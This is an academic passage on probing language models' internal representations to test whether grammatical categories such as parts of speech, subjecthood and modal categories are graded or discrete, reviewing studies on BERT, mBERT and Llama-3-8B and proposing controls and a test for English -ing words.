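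Zhou and Srikumar applied it to 16,860 tokens from an English treebank with the 17 Universal Dependencies tags. BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-base and ELMo each yielded 17 clusters, one for each tag, so a flat boundary can separate any two tags in the training data. This result reflects the representations and not just their high dimensionality, because in BERT-base's 768 dimensions a flat boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points randomly labelled as two groups, but almost never 16,860.

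DirectProbe's cluster count does not show that the classes are discrete, for the same reason that perfect probe accuracy does not. DirectProbe reports two clusters for both model A and model B, wherever the guideline puts the border, although the clusters in model B almost touch. If gerunds formed a separate group, but the corpus tagged them all as verbs and no noun lay between them and the other verbs, DirectProbe would merge the two groups and the count would not rise.

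RoBERTa-large yielded 1,487 clusters, but a linear classifier could still fit 99.97% of the same training tokens, all but about five, so the number of clusters is not evidence of blurred classes. A single token inside the wrong hull can stop two large clusters from merging, so a few such tokens can leave the data in many clusters. Zhou and Srikumar suggest that one could discard clusters of only one or two tokens as noise, but they kept them all in their experiments.

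The distance between clusters is better evidence about gradience than the number of clusters. Zhou and Srikumar measure the gap between the hulls of two clusters. In model A this gap is 2, while in model B it shrinks towards 0 as the researcher adds more tokens. In the last layer of BERT-base, the smallest gap between any two tags grew from 0.30 to 0.77 after the researchers fine-tuned the model to predict the tags. Training on hard labels may have made the classes more distinct, but the gap would also grow if training had only scaled up all the vectors.

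One could measure the gap between nouns and verbs with and without gerunds. A much wider gap without them would suggest that gerunds lie between the clear members of the two classes. But the gap depends on the closest few tokens, so a couple of odd words or tagging errors could produce the same result. The effect of removing gerunds would therefore need to be compared with the effect of removing equally large groups of other tokens.

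Zhou and Srikumar also compared the distances between tags with a classifier's mistakes. They divided the distances into three equal ranges, and 99% of the errors on parts of speech involved pairs in the lowest range. That range contained 102 of the 136 pairs, which makes the result less striking.

The distances measured by this procedure can also pick out single tokens with debatable labels for linguists to look at again. In one test on the meanings of prepositions and possessives, annotators had given "our" in "our new mobile number" a general label for relations between a whole and its attributes. BERT placed it near examples of possession, a narrower category for things that people can give away and that have monetary value. It is debatable whether a phone number fits that category, and Zhou and Srikumar say it is unclear whether BERT makes this distinction.

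### Distance from a cluster's centre

In *Part-of-Speech Context Vectors*, Ma and Vogel (2026) give the prototype view a geometric form, in which a member belongs to a cluster more strongly the closer it lies to the centre. They clustered tags rather than tokens and did not use a language model. The British National Corpus has 55 tags for words, including separate ones for singular and plural nouns. For each tag, Ma and Vogel counted the tags in the two positions before it and the two after.

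Each tag's vector has 84 numbers, one for each of the 20 most frequent neighbouring tags and a catch-all for the rest, in each of the four positions. In what may be called the association version, the number for tag *t* with neighbour *c* at position *x* is

max(0, log₂ [*p*(*c* at *x* | *t*) / *p*(*c* at *x*)]).

If articles made up 8% of all words but 32% of the words just before a singular noun, this number would be log₂(32/8) = 2. A simpler version uses only the probability *p*(*c* at *x* | *t*).

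Ma and Vogel then grouped the vectors with *k-means*, which places a fixed number of centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. They chose nine centres because the corpus sorts the 55 tags into nine broader classes. Kappa between the clusters and these classes was 0.47 in the association version and 0.40 in the simpler one.

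In the association version, agreement (kappa) was 0.90 for nouns but only 0.38 for verbs. Ma and Vogel attribute the low score for verbs to the different neighbours of finite verbs, participles and auxiliaries. Cardinal numbers, which the corpus counts as adjectives, were grouped with the nouns. The negation "not" was grouped with the infinitive marker "to", which also comes before a bare verb. For conjunctions, kappa was 0.73 in the association version and −0.06 in the simpler one, so whether they emerge as a class can depend on how the researcher turns the counts into vectors.

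The method works out which tags belong together, but Ma and Vogel had to set the number of groups, nine, in advance. They also left out the corpus's 30 ambiguity tags, which make up 3.5% of its items. The automatic tagger used these tags when it could not choose confidently between two classes, so the excluded items probably include many of the words that matter most for gradience. Ma and Vogel mention that these items could be assigned to the nearest cluster afterwards, but comparing their distances to the two nearest centres would be more informative.

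A token's distance from one class centre can't separate Aarts's two kinds of gradience. Suppose the nouns are centred at (−1, 0) and the verbs at (1, 0). Tokens at (0, 0) and (−1, 1) are both at a distance of 1 from the noun centre, but the first is also 1 from the verb centre, while the second is 2.24 from it. Only the token at (0, 0) could show gradience between the classes; the other is an unusual noun. Even (0, 0) might be the centre of a separate class of gerunds, which k-means would miss if it were set to find only two clusters. Discrete classes would also give a graded set of distances, because every point has some distance from a centre.

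Ma and Vogel test a graded theory more directly, without using the clusters. The theory, by the linguist Anderson, orders categories from modal verbs, which are purely predicative, through infinitives, adjectives and nouns to names, which are purely referential. In the association version, tags further apart in this order tended to have more distant vectors (rank correlation of 0.49). The correlation is based on 31 pairs drawn from only nine tags, so the pairs are not independent and the result is weaker evidence than 31 independent pairs would provide.

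This measurement cannot place "painting" in "his painting the house", because each tag has only one vector. The vector for a tag that covers *-ing* forms averages over every construction where those forms occur, much as a static word vector averages over every use of "drink". The same measurement would work on a language model's representations of single tokens if the researcher reported each token's distance to every cluster centre and tried several numbers of clusters.

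### Parts of speech in a sparse autoencoder

A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that rewrites a representation using a very large set of units, called *latents*, of which only a few are active at a time. It learns by reconstructing the original vector from the active latents, so its training requires no grammatical labels. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) examines an autoencoder for the language model Llama-3-8B that turns a vector of 4,096 numbers into 131,072 latents, nearly all of them zero for any given token.

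They used GUM, an English treebank of about 252,000 tokens from many genres, and took the representations from layer 30, near the model's output. When the model split a word into several pieces, they used the first. For each Universal Dependencies tag, they trained a logistic regression to distinguish its tokens from all others, using a penalty that sets most weights to zero. They took the latents with positive weights as the candidates for that tag and ranked them by weight. The autoencoder found its latents without labels, but the groups of latents depend on the corpus tags.

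To decide how many latents belong to a tag's group, Bondielli and colleagues define the coverage of the top *k* latents as

Cov(*k*) = (tokens with the tag on which at least one of the *k* latents is active) / (all tokens with the tag).

The group is the shortest list of latents that reaches 95% coverage. Suppose the top latent for determiners is active on 80 of 100 determiners, the next on 10 of the remaining 20, and the third on 6 of the remaining 10. Coverage rises from 80% to 90% to 96%, so the group has three latents.

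The 17 groups contain 498 different latents, 12% of which serve two or more tags. A classifier using only these latents tagged 87% of tokens correctly in cross-validation, compared with 24% for one using the same number of other latents. In this autoencoder, Llama-3-8B's information about nouns is therefore found in a group of latents, rather than in a single "noun latent" or scattered over all 131,072.

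The groups differ greatly in size. Coordinating conjunctions need about 4 latents, nouns 34 and adjectives about 81. Bondielli and colleagues warn that size mainly tracks lexical variety, so these figures don't show that conjunctions are a sharper category than adjectives. A class with a handful of unchanging words, such as "and" and "or", needs only one latent per word and no general category. Nouns are a partial exception, because they are far more varied than adjectives but need fewer than half as many latents. Some noun latents must therefore be active on a wide range of words.

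Bondielli and colleagues then checked on held-out text whether each group is active only on its own tag. Their *distinctiveness* score divides the rate at which a group is active on its own tag by the sum of its rates on all 17 tags. The average score was 0.27, on a scale where 1 means no overlap and 0.06 means that every rate is the same. With a rate of 95% on the matching tag, a score of 0.27 corresponds to an average rate of about 16% on the other tags. The table lists some of the main overlaps.

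| Tag | Overlaps with | Explanation by Bondielli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | Noun | Same form in both classes, as in "to drink" and "the drink" |
| Subordinating conjunction | Adposition, verb | Shared forms such as "after" and "since", and similar positions |
| Adjective | Noun, proper noun, adverb | Nouns that modify other nouns; adjectives and adverbs with overlapping uses |
| Proper noun | Noun | Similar positions in the sentence |
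| Interjection | Many tags | Annotators tag words such as "like", "well" and "God" as interjections in some uses |

### Gradience or shared word forms

Groups of latents could overlap because the categories shade into each other, but most of the explanations in the table do not require borderline tokens. For example, if a noun latent is active on the ambiguous word "drink" in "they drink coffee", it may be responding to the word's form rather than to anything noun-like about this use.

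Bondielli and colleagues tested how much their results depend on word forms by assigning each word type a random tag and retraining the probe. Accuracy was 0.54 with the random tags and 0.88 with the real ones, and they conclude from this that lexical identity plays a minor role. The gap shows that the probe had learned more than an arbitrary list of words and tags. However, a probe on the model's initial vectors, which do not depend on context, also reached 0.88. The accuracy of the latents is therefore no evidence that they represent a word's class in its sentence, which is what gradience concerns.

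A comparison across layers also suggests that much of the overlap comes from ambiguous word forms. If so, the overlap should be greatest in the early layers, where the vectors contain little context, and fall as later layers use the surrounding words to tell the classes apart. Average distinctiveness rose from 0.15 at layer 2 to 0.32 at layer 15, which fits this explanation, but fell to 0.27 at layer 30. Each layer has its own autoencoder, so differences between the autoencoders may also contribute to these changes.

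Shared forms can't explain all of the overlap. In simple test sentences such as "There is a dog", some adjective latents were active although the sentence contains no adjective, and more became active when the researchers added "loyal". Similarly, some adverb latents were active in "I walk". This may be because a layer so near the output carries information about the next word, and an adverb is likely to follow "I walk", but Bondielli and colleagues did not test this. Other latents marked the start of a sentence. They were active on "I" in "I saw the cute cat", but on "1" instead when the researchers put "1." in front. "Dog" is a clear example of a noun and "I" of a pronoun, so overlap on these words is not a sign of a fuzzy border.

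The definition of a group also adds some overlap, because a group counts as active when any one of its latents is active. If each of the 81 adjective latents were active on 0.2% of other tokens, independently of the rest, the group would be active on 15% of those tokens. This can't be the main cause of overlap, since the group for coordinating conjunctions has only about four latents and is still less distinctive (0.26) than the adjective group (0.31). Even so, a 15% overlap does not necessarily reflect a relationship between two classes. The definition also ignores how strongly a latent is active, although strength would be the natural place to look for a difference of degree.

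To separate gradience from shared word forms, one would have to keep the form the same and change only the context. Because Llama-3-8B reads from left to right, the differences have to come before "painting":

- "his careful painting", with a possessive and an adjective before a noun
- "his carefully painting", with a possessive and an adverb before a gerund
- "he is carefully painting", with an auxiliary and an adverb before a verb.

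If the noun latents were equally active on "painting" in all three contexts, they would be responding to the word form. If they were most active in the noun phrase, least active after "he is", and in between for the gerund, the shared word form could not explain the difference. The pattern would have to hold for many verbs besides "paint", and for single tokens as well as on average.

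## Training on clear cases and testing on borderline ones

A corpus label for a borderline token often records nothing more than a guideline's ruling. A researcher can keep such rulings out of a probe by leaving the borderline tokens out of its training data. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a probe to separate two sets of tokens whose class nobody disputes.
2. Check it on held-out tokens of the same two kinds.
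3. Run it on the disputed tokens and keep the whole distribution of scores.
4. Find out which properties of the disputed tokens predict their scores.

If a probe trained only on clear cases scores the disputed tokens halfway between the two classes, it did not learn this from labels on those tokens. But the probe outputs a score for any vector, so a halfway score may mean that a token is borderline, or only that the probe is extrapolating to input unlike its training data.

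### Three grammatical roles and two case systems

*Deep Subjecthood* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues, 2021) applied the procedure to grammatical subjects in multilingual BERT (mBERT), a 2018 model trained on text in about 100 languages. The paper distinguished three roles. In "the lawyer chased the dog", "the lawyer" is a *transitive subject* and "the dog" is its *object*. In "the lawyer laughed", which has no object, "the lawyer" is an *intransitive subject*.

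Languages that mark these roles with case endings rarely have a separate case for each. *Nominative* languages give both kinds of subject the same case, while *ergative* languages give intransitive subjects the same case as objects.

| Role | Example | Case in a nominative language | Case in an ergative language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive subject | *She* chased the dog | nominative | ergative |
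| Intransitive subject | *She* laughed | nominative | absolutive |
| Object | The dog chased *her* | accusative | absolutive |

English pronouns follow the nominative pattern. If English were ergative and kept "she" for transitive subjects, people would say "her laughed". Basque is ergative, while Hindi and Urdu mix the two systems. *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) states that a Hindi subject takes the ergative marker "ne" only if the clause is transitive and its verb is perfective, meaning that the verb presents the action as complete.

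A transitive clause does not show which system a language has, because both systems mark the subject differently from the object. Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore trained their probes only on transitive clauses and tested them on intransitive subjects.

Even in languages like English, where everyone agrees that intransitive subjects are subjects, many functional linguists hold that some subjects are better examples than others. Bernard Comrie, for instance, describes the clearest subjects as both the agent, who performs the action, and the topic, which the sentence is about. "He" in "he kicked the ball" is both, but "the lake" in "the lake froze" is not an agent.

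### Intransitive subjects in multilingual BERT

For each of 24 languages, the researchers took 1,012 transitive subjects and 1,012 objects from a Universal Dependencies treebank. They chose this number because it was the most they could get from the Basque treebank. They used only nouns and proper nouns, and set passive subjects aside for a separate test.

They counted a subject as intransitive if the annotation listed no object for its verb. This rule mislabels some transitive subjects as intransitive in languages that let speakers drop the object.

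Papadimitriou and colleagues trained a separate probe for each language and layer, 312 in all. Each probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units. Accuracy on transitive subjects and objects was highest at layers 7 to 10, where it passed 90% for most languages.

At these layers, the probes classified most intransitive subjects as subjects, but less consistently than transitive ones. The difference was largest in Basque, Hindi and Urdu. At layer 10, the probabilities for intransitive subjects in these three languages spread much further towards the object end than in the other 21.

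None of the three probes clearly grouped intransitive subjects with objects, as a fully ergative system would. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to mBERT's training data, which comes mostly from nominative languages. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) makes it less likely that ergative marking is inherently hard for language models to learn. Models trained on artificial grammars generally learned to mark transitive subjects, averaging 93.2% accuracy for nominative grammars and more for ergative ones. However, that experiment tested the models' choices between sentences and did not examine their representations.

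Case endings offer a simpler explanation for the Basque result. Transitive subjects have an ergative ending, which objects and intransitive subjects lack. A probe that had learned only to detect this ending would tend to classify intransitive subjects as objects, even if mBERT had no general representation of ergativity.

A second experiment makes this explanation less plausible. The researchers ran each probe on the other languages without retraining it. At layer 10, the probes correctly classified 82.61% of transitive subjects and objects on average, and over 90% for several language pairs. Probes trained on Basque, Hindi or Urdu were also more likely than the rest to classify intransitive subjects in other languages as objects (*p* < 0.05). Some of those languages, such as English, have no case endings on nouns that a probe could detect.

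This evidence still comes from only three languages, and Hindi and Urdu are so closely related that they hardly count as two. Intransitive subjects also scored relatively low in Finnish and Estonian, which are both nominative languages, possibly because both put some intransitive subjects in the partitive, a case that also marks objects.

### Animacy, case and the passive

The fourth step of the procedure is to find what predicts the scores. Papadimitriou and colleagues compared nouns with the same grammatical role, again at layer 10. Being animate was associated with a 16% increase in the probability of being classified as a transitive subject (*p* < 0.01), and being in the nominative or ergative case with a 15% increase (*p* < 0.05).

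Passive subjects were the hardest to classify. "The lawyer" in "the lawyer was chased by a cat" is the grammatical subject, but the cat does the chasing. The paper plots the average probability for each pair of training and test languages. In a layer where the probes clearly separated transitive and intransitive subjects from objects, the averages for passive subjects lay between those of the two groups.

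The researchers conclude that mBERT represents subjecthood as a matter of degree that depends partly on meaning. But passive subjects could average 0.5 either because every one scored 0.5 or because half scored 0.95 and half scored 0.05. Individual passive subjects would be borderline only in the first case, so a histogram of individual token scores would be more informative than the averages.

Even if every passive subject scored 0.5, mBERT would not need to have a graded category. It could instead represent two sharp properties, each as +1 or −1: whether a noun is the grammatical subject, and whether it denotes the one who acts.

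| Noun | Grammatical subject | Acts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive subject | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Object | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Passive subject | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The two properties always agree in this simplified training data, so the probe cannot learn from the labels which one matters. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights would give them equal weight, and passive subjects would score exactly 0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. This intermediate score would come from adding two yes-or-no properties, which is close to Croft's view of word classes.

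Animacy raises the same difficulty. Animate nouns are more likely to be subjects than objects, so a probe can use animacy to separate the two training classes. The 16% effect shows that the probe relied on animacy or on something related to it, but not that mBERT treats "the lake" as less of a subject than "the lawyer".

Intransitive verbs offer a sharper test. Many linguists hold that the subject of a verb like "play" resembles a transitive subject, while the subject of a verb like "freeze" resembles an object. One sign of this is that people say "the frozen lake" but not "the played child". If mBERT represents this contrast, subjects of "freeze" should score closer to objects than subjects of "play" do, even when both subjects are animate.

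In *Interpretable dimensions support an effect of agentivity and telicity on split intransitivity*, Neu, Dillon and Erk (2025) examined the verbs themselves, using static vectors. They defined two axes, each running between two sets of seed words. One axis represented how strongly a verb describes something done by an agent, and the other how strongly it describes an event with a natural endpoint. They compared the positions of 138 intransitive verbs on these axes with people's ratings of phrases like "the frozen lake". As expected, ratings were lower for more agentive verbs and higher for verbs that describe events with an endpoint.

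Each of the 138 verbs could be given a position without a label of its own, but the verbs' ratings still influenced the axes. Neu and colleagues added or removed seed words when doing so improved the fit to the ratings. For agentivity, for example, they kept "think" and "she" as seeds and dropped "intentional" and "volition". The axes therefore fit the same ratings well partly because the seed words were chosen to fit them. A researcher who leaves disputed cases out of training also has to leave them out when choosing layers, seed words and other settings.

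### What later work adds

In a follow-up, *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) tested whether such probes can handle unusual tokens whose class is certain. They trained probes of the same design on English BERT and GPT-2, then tested the probes on nouns in roles that seem unlikely from the word alone, such as "onion" as a subject.

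The probes tended to misclassify these nouns in the early layers and classified them correctly only in later layers. The researchers also swapped subjects and objects to create sentences like "the onion chopped the chef". In the later layers, the probes were highly accurate on both the original and the swapped sentences. When the researchers moved words by up to two places and retrained the probes, accuracy on the unlikely nouns fell to about chance. A noun's approximate position was therefore not enough to identify its role.

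Overall accuracy would have hidden the change between layers, because most nouns have the role one would expect. *Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses* (2022) measured how often this is so. To test how little clauses depend on grammatical cues such as word order, it used classifiers to tell subjects from objects, and their median accuracy across corpora was 87%. The tasks differ, so this number is not an exact baseline for *Deep Subjecthood*, but it suggests that much of the 90% accuracy there could come from the choice of nouns.

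Research on newer models qualifies the original result for passives, though it addresses related questions rather than repeating the experiment. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared sentence vectors in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B. In all four, "the lawyer saved the author" was closer to "the author saved the lawyer", which reverses the meaning, than to "the author was saved by the lawyer", which preserves it. People judged the passive sentence to be more similar.

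Denning and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to detect whether two sentences had the same agent and patient (the one acted on). Accuracy was mostly below 60%, compared with 50% for chance. The information was easier to find in BERT's attention weights, where the best attention head (one of the units that compute these weights) reached 79% accuracy.

These results concern vectors for whole sentences, so they do not contradict a finding about single nouns. The difference in materials may matter more. Denning and colleagues chose sentences in which either person could plausibly have acted on the other, while many passive subjects in a treebank are inanimate. Some of the ambivalence in mBERT may come from the nouns rather than the passive construction. Comparing the same noun in both roles would help test this, as with "the lawyer" in "the lawyer chased a cat" and "the lawyer was chased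 by a cat".

Later work also supports the transfer between languages, though for other grammatical properties and not in every model. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders on Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B to study properties such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages. For some properties, up to half of the most influential latents were the same across languages. Removing all latents shared by at least two languages cut the average performance of probes on Llama-3-8B to 61%. But *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found mixed results when it tested grammaticality probes on languages they had not been trained on. The probes' success rate fell only slightly in Llama models but drastically in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B.

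Comparisons between languages also require probes that work about equally well in each language. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) trained probes on the multilingual model XGLM-1.7B to distinguish correct from incorrect subject–verb agreement in 17 languages. Accuracy was 75.5% for Basque but only 43.3% for Urdu and 37.5% for Hindi, where guessing would give 50%. Probes transferred less well between languages with more different grammars (correlation of −0.66), but their accuracy on their own languages also fell as grammatical difference increased (−0.74), and Rahbar could not separate the two effects.

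Papadimitriou and colleagues mention in *Deep Subjecthood* that the Basque probe was difficult to train. A poor probe tends to give less extreme probabilities to every kind of noun, so the wider spread of intransitive subjects in Basque could be partly due to the probe's quality. The comparison between languages would be more reliable if the researchers weakened the better probes, for example by training them on fewer nouns, until all the probes had the same accuracy on transitive clauses.

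Rahbar also shows that treating language pairs as independent can overstate the evidence. The 17 languages form 272 ordered pairs. One apparent effect of distance between languages had a *p*-value of 0.0006 when the analysis did this, but 0.155 when it treated the languages as the units.

### Probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable

*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared probe scores directly with people's judgements of borderline cases, which *Deep Subjecthood* did not do. It used four modal categories for events. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday inconceivable, because the last phrase makes no sense in any world. The study tested 11 models from the GPT-2, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 families, with up to 13 billion parameters.

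For each pair of categories, they took sentences that differed only in the critical word, such as "someone chilled a drink using ice" and "someone chilled a drink using fire". They saved the vectors at the final full stop, **r**ᵢ⁺ for one category and **r**ᵢ⁻ for the other, and averaged the differences over *N* pairs:

**v** = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (**r**ᵢ⁺ − **r**ᵢ⁻).

This *modal difference vector* is the difference between the average representations of the two categories, so it is a *mass-mean probe*. Computing it requires only those two averages, whereas the 64-unit network in *Deep Subjecthood* had about 49,000 weights to fit from 2,024 nouns. This left far more room for chance features to affect the network's scores on new kinds of noun.

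To classify a new pair of sentences, Lepori and colleagues multiplied each sentence's vector by **v** and checked which product was larger. They tested this on three other data sets, where events were impossible or inconceivable for different reasons, as in "someone is about to be born with 2 wings" or "the laptop bought the teacher". In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, classifying with the difference vectors was on average at least as accurate as using the probability the model gave to each sentence, and sometimes much more accurate. Results for smaller models were mixed.

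All these tests used researchers' labels. Lepori and colleagues then tested whether the same vectors could predict how people split over a sentence's category. They described each sentence by three numbers, its positions along the probable–improbable, improbable–impossible and impossible–inconceivable vectors. They trained a logistic regression on these numbers, using the proportion of people who chose each category as soft labels. To predict the proportions for each sentence, they trained the regression on all the others.

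The predictions were compared with people's answers on three measures: the correlation between predicted and actual proportions, the average squared error, and the correlation between the entropies of the two distributions. A high correlation between proportions may come mostly from sentences on which people agree. The entropy correlation is a better test of gradience because it measures whether the predictions are less certain for sentences on which people are more divided. The difference vectors generally did better on these measures than sentence probability, random directions and the main directions of variation in the representations.

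Lepori and colleagues show the correlations only as bar charts, but they also list some predictions for Gemma-2-9B. The table gives the proportion of people who called an event possible and two predictions of that proportion.

| Someone is about to... | People | From difference vectors | From sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
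| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

On these six examples, the predictions from the difference vectors are off by 0.08 on average, and those from sentence probability by 0.37. But sentence probability is slightly closer on the one borderline event, staying awake for five days. It gives every event a score of about 0.6, so it will be close whenever people are divided. A middling score on a borderline case is informative only if the same method gives extreme scores to clear cases.

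For the data set with all four categories, leaving out any one of the three vectors made the predictions significantly worse, so people's answers depend on more than a single scale from probable to inconceivable. The vectors also seem to correspond to different things, since positions on the probable–improbable vector correlated with people's ratings of how likely an event was, while positions on the impossible–inconceivable vector correlated with how easy a sentence was to picture.

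### When a middling score is only extrapolation

As the example of gerunds on a curve showed, a middling score gives a token's position along only one direction, and the token may be far from both classes in other directions. Suppose subjects lie at (2, 0) and objects at (−2, 0), and the probe's score is the first coordinate. A preposition at (0, 10) then scores 0, which gives a probability of 0.5, although it is more than 10 units from both classes.

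*Deep Subjecthood* contains some evidence against this explanation. Intransitive and passive subjects were both absent from the training data, yet the probes classified most intransitive subjects as subjects and gave middling results only for the passive ones. Novelty alone is therefore not enough to produce a middling score. Probes trained on ergative languages also scored the same intransitive subjects in other languages differently from probes trained on nominative languages. Unfamiliar test tokens alone cannot explain that difference, though differences in probe quality might.

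The probes in the follow-up still identified the subject and object in later layers when the nouns were swapped, as in "The onion chopped the chef", which is much stranger than most passives. This shows that the probes can extrapolate to unlikely words in a familiar role, but not that they can extrapolate to a new role. None of this evidence rules out explaining the passive as the sum of two sharp properties.

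Papadimitriou and colleagues defend their method by arguing that even a powerful probe could not have learned from the labels whether a language is ergative, because the training data do not contain that information. This answers the worry that a probe might succeed by memorising, but it does not address how the probe classifies vectors far from its training data.

The modal study answers the extrapolation objection more directly because it departs from the strict procedure. The difference vectors came from researchers' labels, but the regression that turned positions into proportions was also trained on sentences people disagreed about. A prediction of 0.67 for staying awake for five days therefore means that this event lies near others about which people disagreed, and is not just the default output for an unfamiliar input. For the data set with all four categories, however, the vectors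 came from the same sentences whose proportions the regression later predicted. The other two data sets are a cleaner test because their sentences were not used to find the vectors.

People's answers are a better standard than a guideline, but they also have limits. Lepori and colleagues included sentences that as few as four people had classified, which gives only a rough estimate of the share of people who would choose each category. People may also have been sure of their own answers about staying awake for five days, and disagreed because they had different beliefs about the human body.

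Running the probe on tokens from neither class would strengthen either study. If verbs and prepositions scored about as high as passive subjects on a subject–object probe, a score near 0.5 could simply mean "neither". It would also help to retrain the probe several times from different random starting weights. Training data only loosely constrain a neural network's scores in regions with no training tokens, so scores that change a lot between runs would suggest extrapolation.

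### A proposed test for words in -ing

The following design is a proposal, and its outcome is unknown. It applies the procedure to the border between nouns and verbs in the "painting" series, with five sets of tokens.

| Set | Examples | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Clear nouns | "an old painting", "clothing is expensive" | Training and held-out check |
| Clear verbs | "she is painting the house", "she is painting" | Training and held-out check |
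| Disputed words | "his painting of the house" (activity), "his painting the house" | Testing only |
| Clear but atypical words | "they are building a wall", "the reading on the dial" | Testing only |
| Neither noun nor verb | "during", "nothing", "a very interesting book" | Testing only |

All the training words end in "-ing", because if the probe were trained on words like "table" and "eat", the disputed words would differ from the training words in their ending as well as their construction. The training sentences should include verbs without an object and nouns without an article or possessive. Otherwise the probe could rely only on objects, articles and possessives, and "his painting the house", which has both a possessive and an object, would get a middling score for the same reason as the passive subjects in the worked example. Including these sentences can reduce the problem but not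 eliminate it, because no clear verb follows a possessive.

The verbs from which the test words are formed should not occur in training. With a left-to-right model, the vectors for both training and testing also have to come from the end of the phrase.

The atypical words serve the same purpose as the onion in the follow-up study. "Building" is often a noun and "reading" often a verb, but their class in these examples is clear. If the probe misclassifies them, it is relying too heavily on the word itself, and its scores for gerunds are not worth interpreting. If it classifies them correctly but gives "during" and "nothing" the same scores as "his painting the house", its middle scores do not distinguish borderline words from words that are neither nouns nor verbs.

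If the probe passes both checks, the researcher can change one property of the disputed phrases at a time. "His painting the house" could become "his carefully painting the house", which adds an adverb, or "painting the house" as the subject of a sentence, which removes the possessive. If the category is graded, the scores should shift a little with each change. If there is a sharp border at the direct object, the scores should stay close to those of verbs as long as the phrase has a direct object, and jump to those of nouns when "of the house" replaces it.

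Soft labels for the disputed words would show whether the probe gives intermediate scores to the same sentences that divide people. The scores would first have to be well calibrated, meaning that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. With 40 verbs and 25 sentences for each, the test would have 1,000 tokens, but the analysis should treat the verbs as the independent units, since sentences with the same verb are likely to get similar scores.

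## Ruling out other causes of an intermediate score

Suppose a probe gives "painting" in "his painting the house" a 0.5 probability of being a verb. Graded membership is only one possible explanation. The probe may have memorised the word "painting", the researcher may have averaged over several uses of it, or training may have pushed all scores towards the middle. The probe may also be following some other graded property that tends to go with verbs. Each of these causes calls for a different check. (Annotation errors can also mislead, but rereading the sentences will usually expose them.)

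### Memorised word forms

A probe that recognises a word can often tag it without using the rest of the sentence. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of "walk", which a probe could learn to tag as a verb. Such memorisation can also produce intermediate scores. If annotators tagged "painting" as a noun in 60% of the training tokens and as a verb in 40%, a probe that only recognises the word minimises its loss by giving every token a 0.4 probability of being a verb. "An old painting" and "she is painting" would then get the same score as a gerund use of the word.

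*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how easily a probe memorises words. In its *control task*, every token of a word type gets the same randomly drawn tag, so "dog" might be an adverb throughout the corpus. The random tags have roughly the same frequencies as the real ones but are unrelated to grammar, so the probe has to learn them word by word. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. The table shows the paper's results for the first layer of ELMo, using 45 Penn Treebank tags.

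| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large network is far better at memorising random tags. It outperformed the linear probe mainly in separating nouns from adjectives. In "rental equipment", for example, annotators had tagged "rental" as an adjective, while the linear probe tagged it as a noun. Hewitt and Liang regard this as a subtle distinction that the network detects better. But linguists dispute many such cases, and a network that can learn 92.8% of random tags could also have memorised the annotators' decisions about individual words.

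The layer matters too. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer. An intermediate score from an early layer is therefore more likely to reflect word identity than one from a later layer.

Researchers disagree about how much selectivity proves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. Its prompting-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study, but the other tests suggested the opposite. The assumption is doubtful partly because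 a language model's vectors usually identify the word, and the word determines the random tag.

Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks also remove ambiguity, since "love" would be either a noun everywhere or a verb everywhere. This limitation is serious here because memorisation produces intermediate scores for the very words that annotators tag in more than one way. A probe could be highly selective overall and still score "painting" by its word form.

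A different kind of control avoids this problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed a model's internal states at different positions in its written reasoning. The probes could have succeeded by detecting the position alone, so the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained new probes on them. For word classes, one could shuffle the NOUN and VERB labels among the tokens of each word. "Painting" would keep its 60 to 40 split, but the labels would no longer match the sentences. If the original probe and one trained on the shuffled labels give similar scores to the gerund and the clear uses of "painting", the original probe is relying on the word form.

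Splitting the data by word type is simpler. Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe has to guess the random tag of any word type it did not see in training. If the training and test data share no types, memorising tags cannot help with the real task either.

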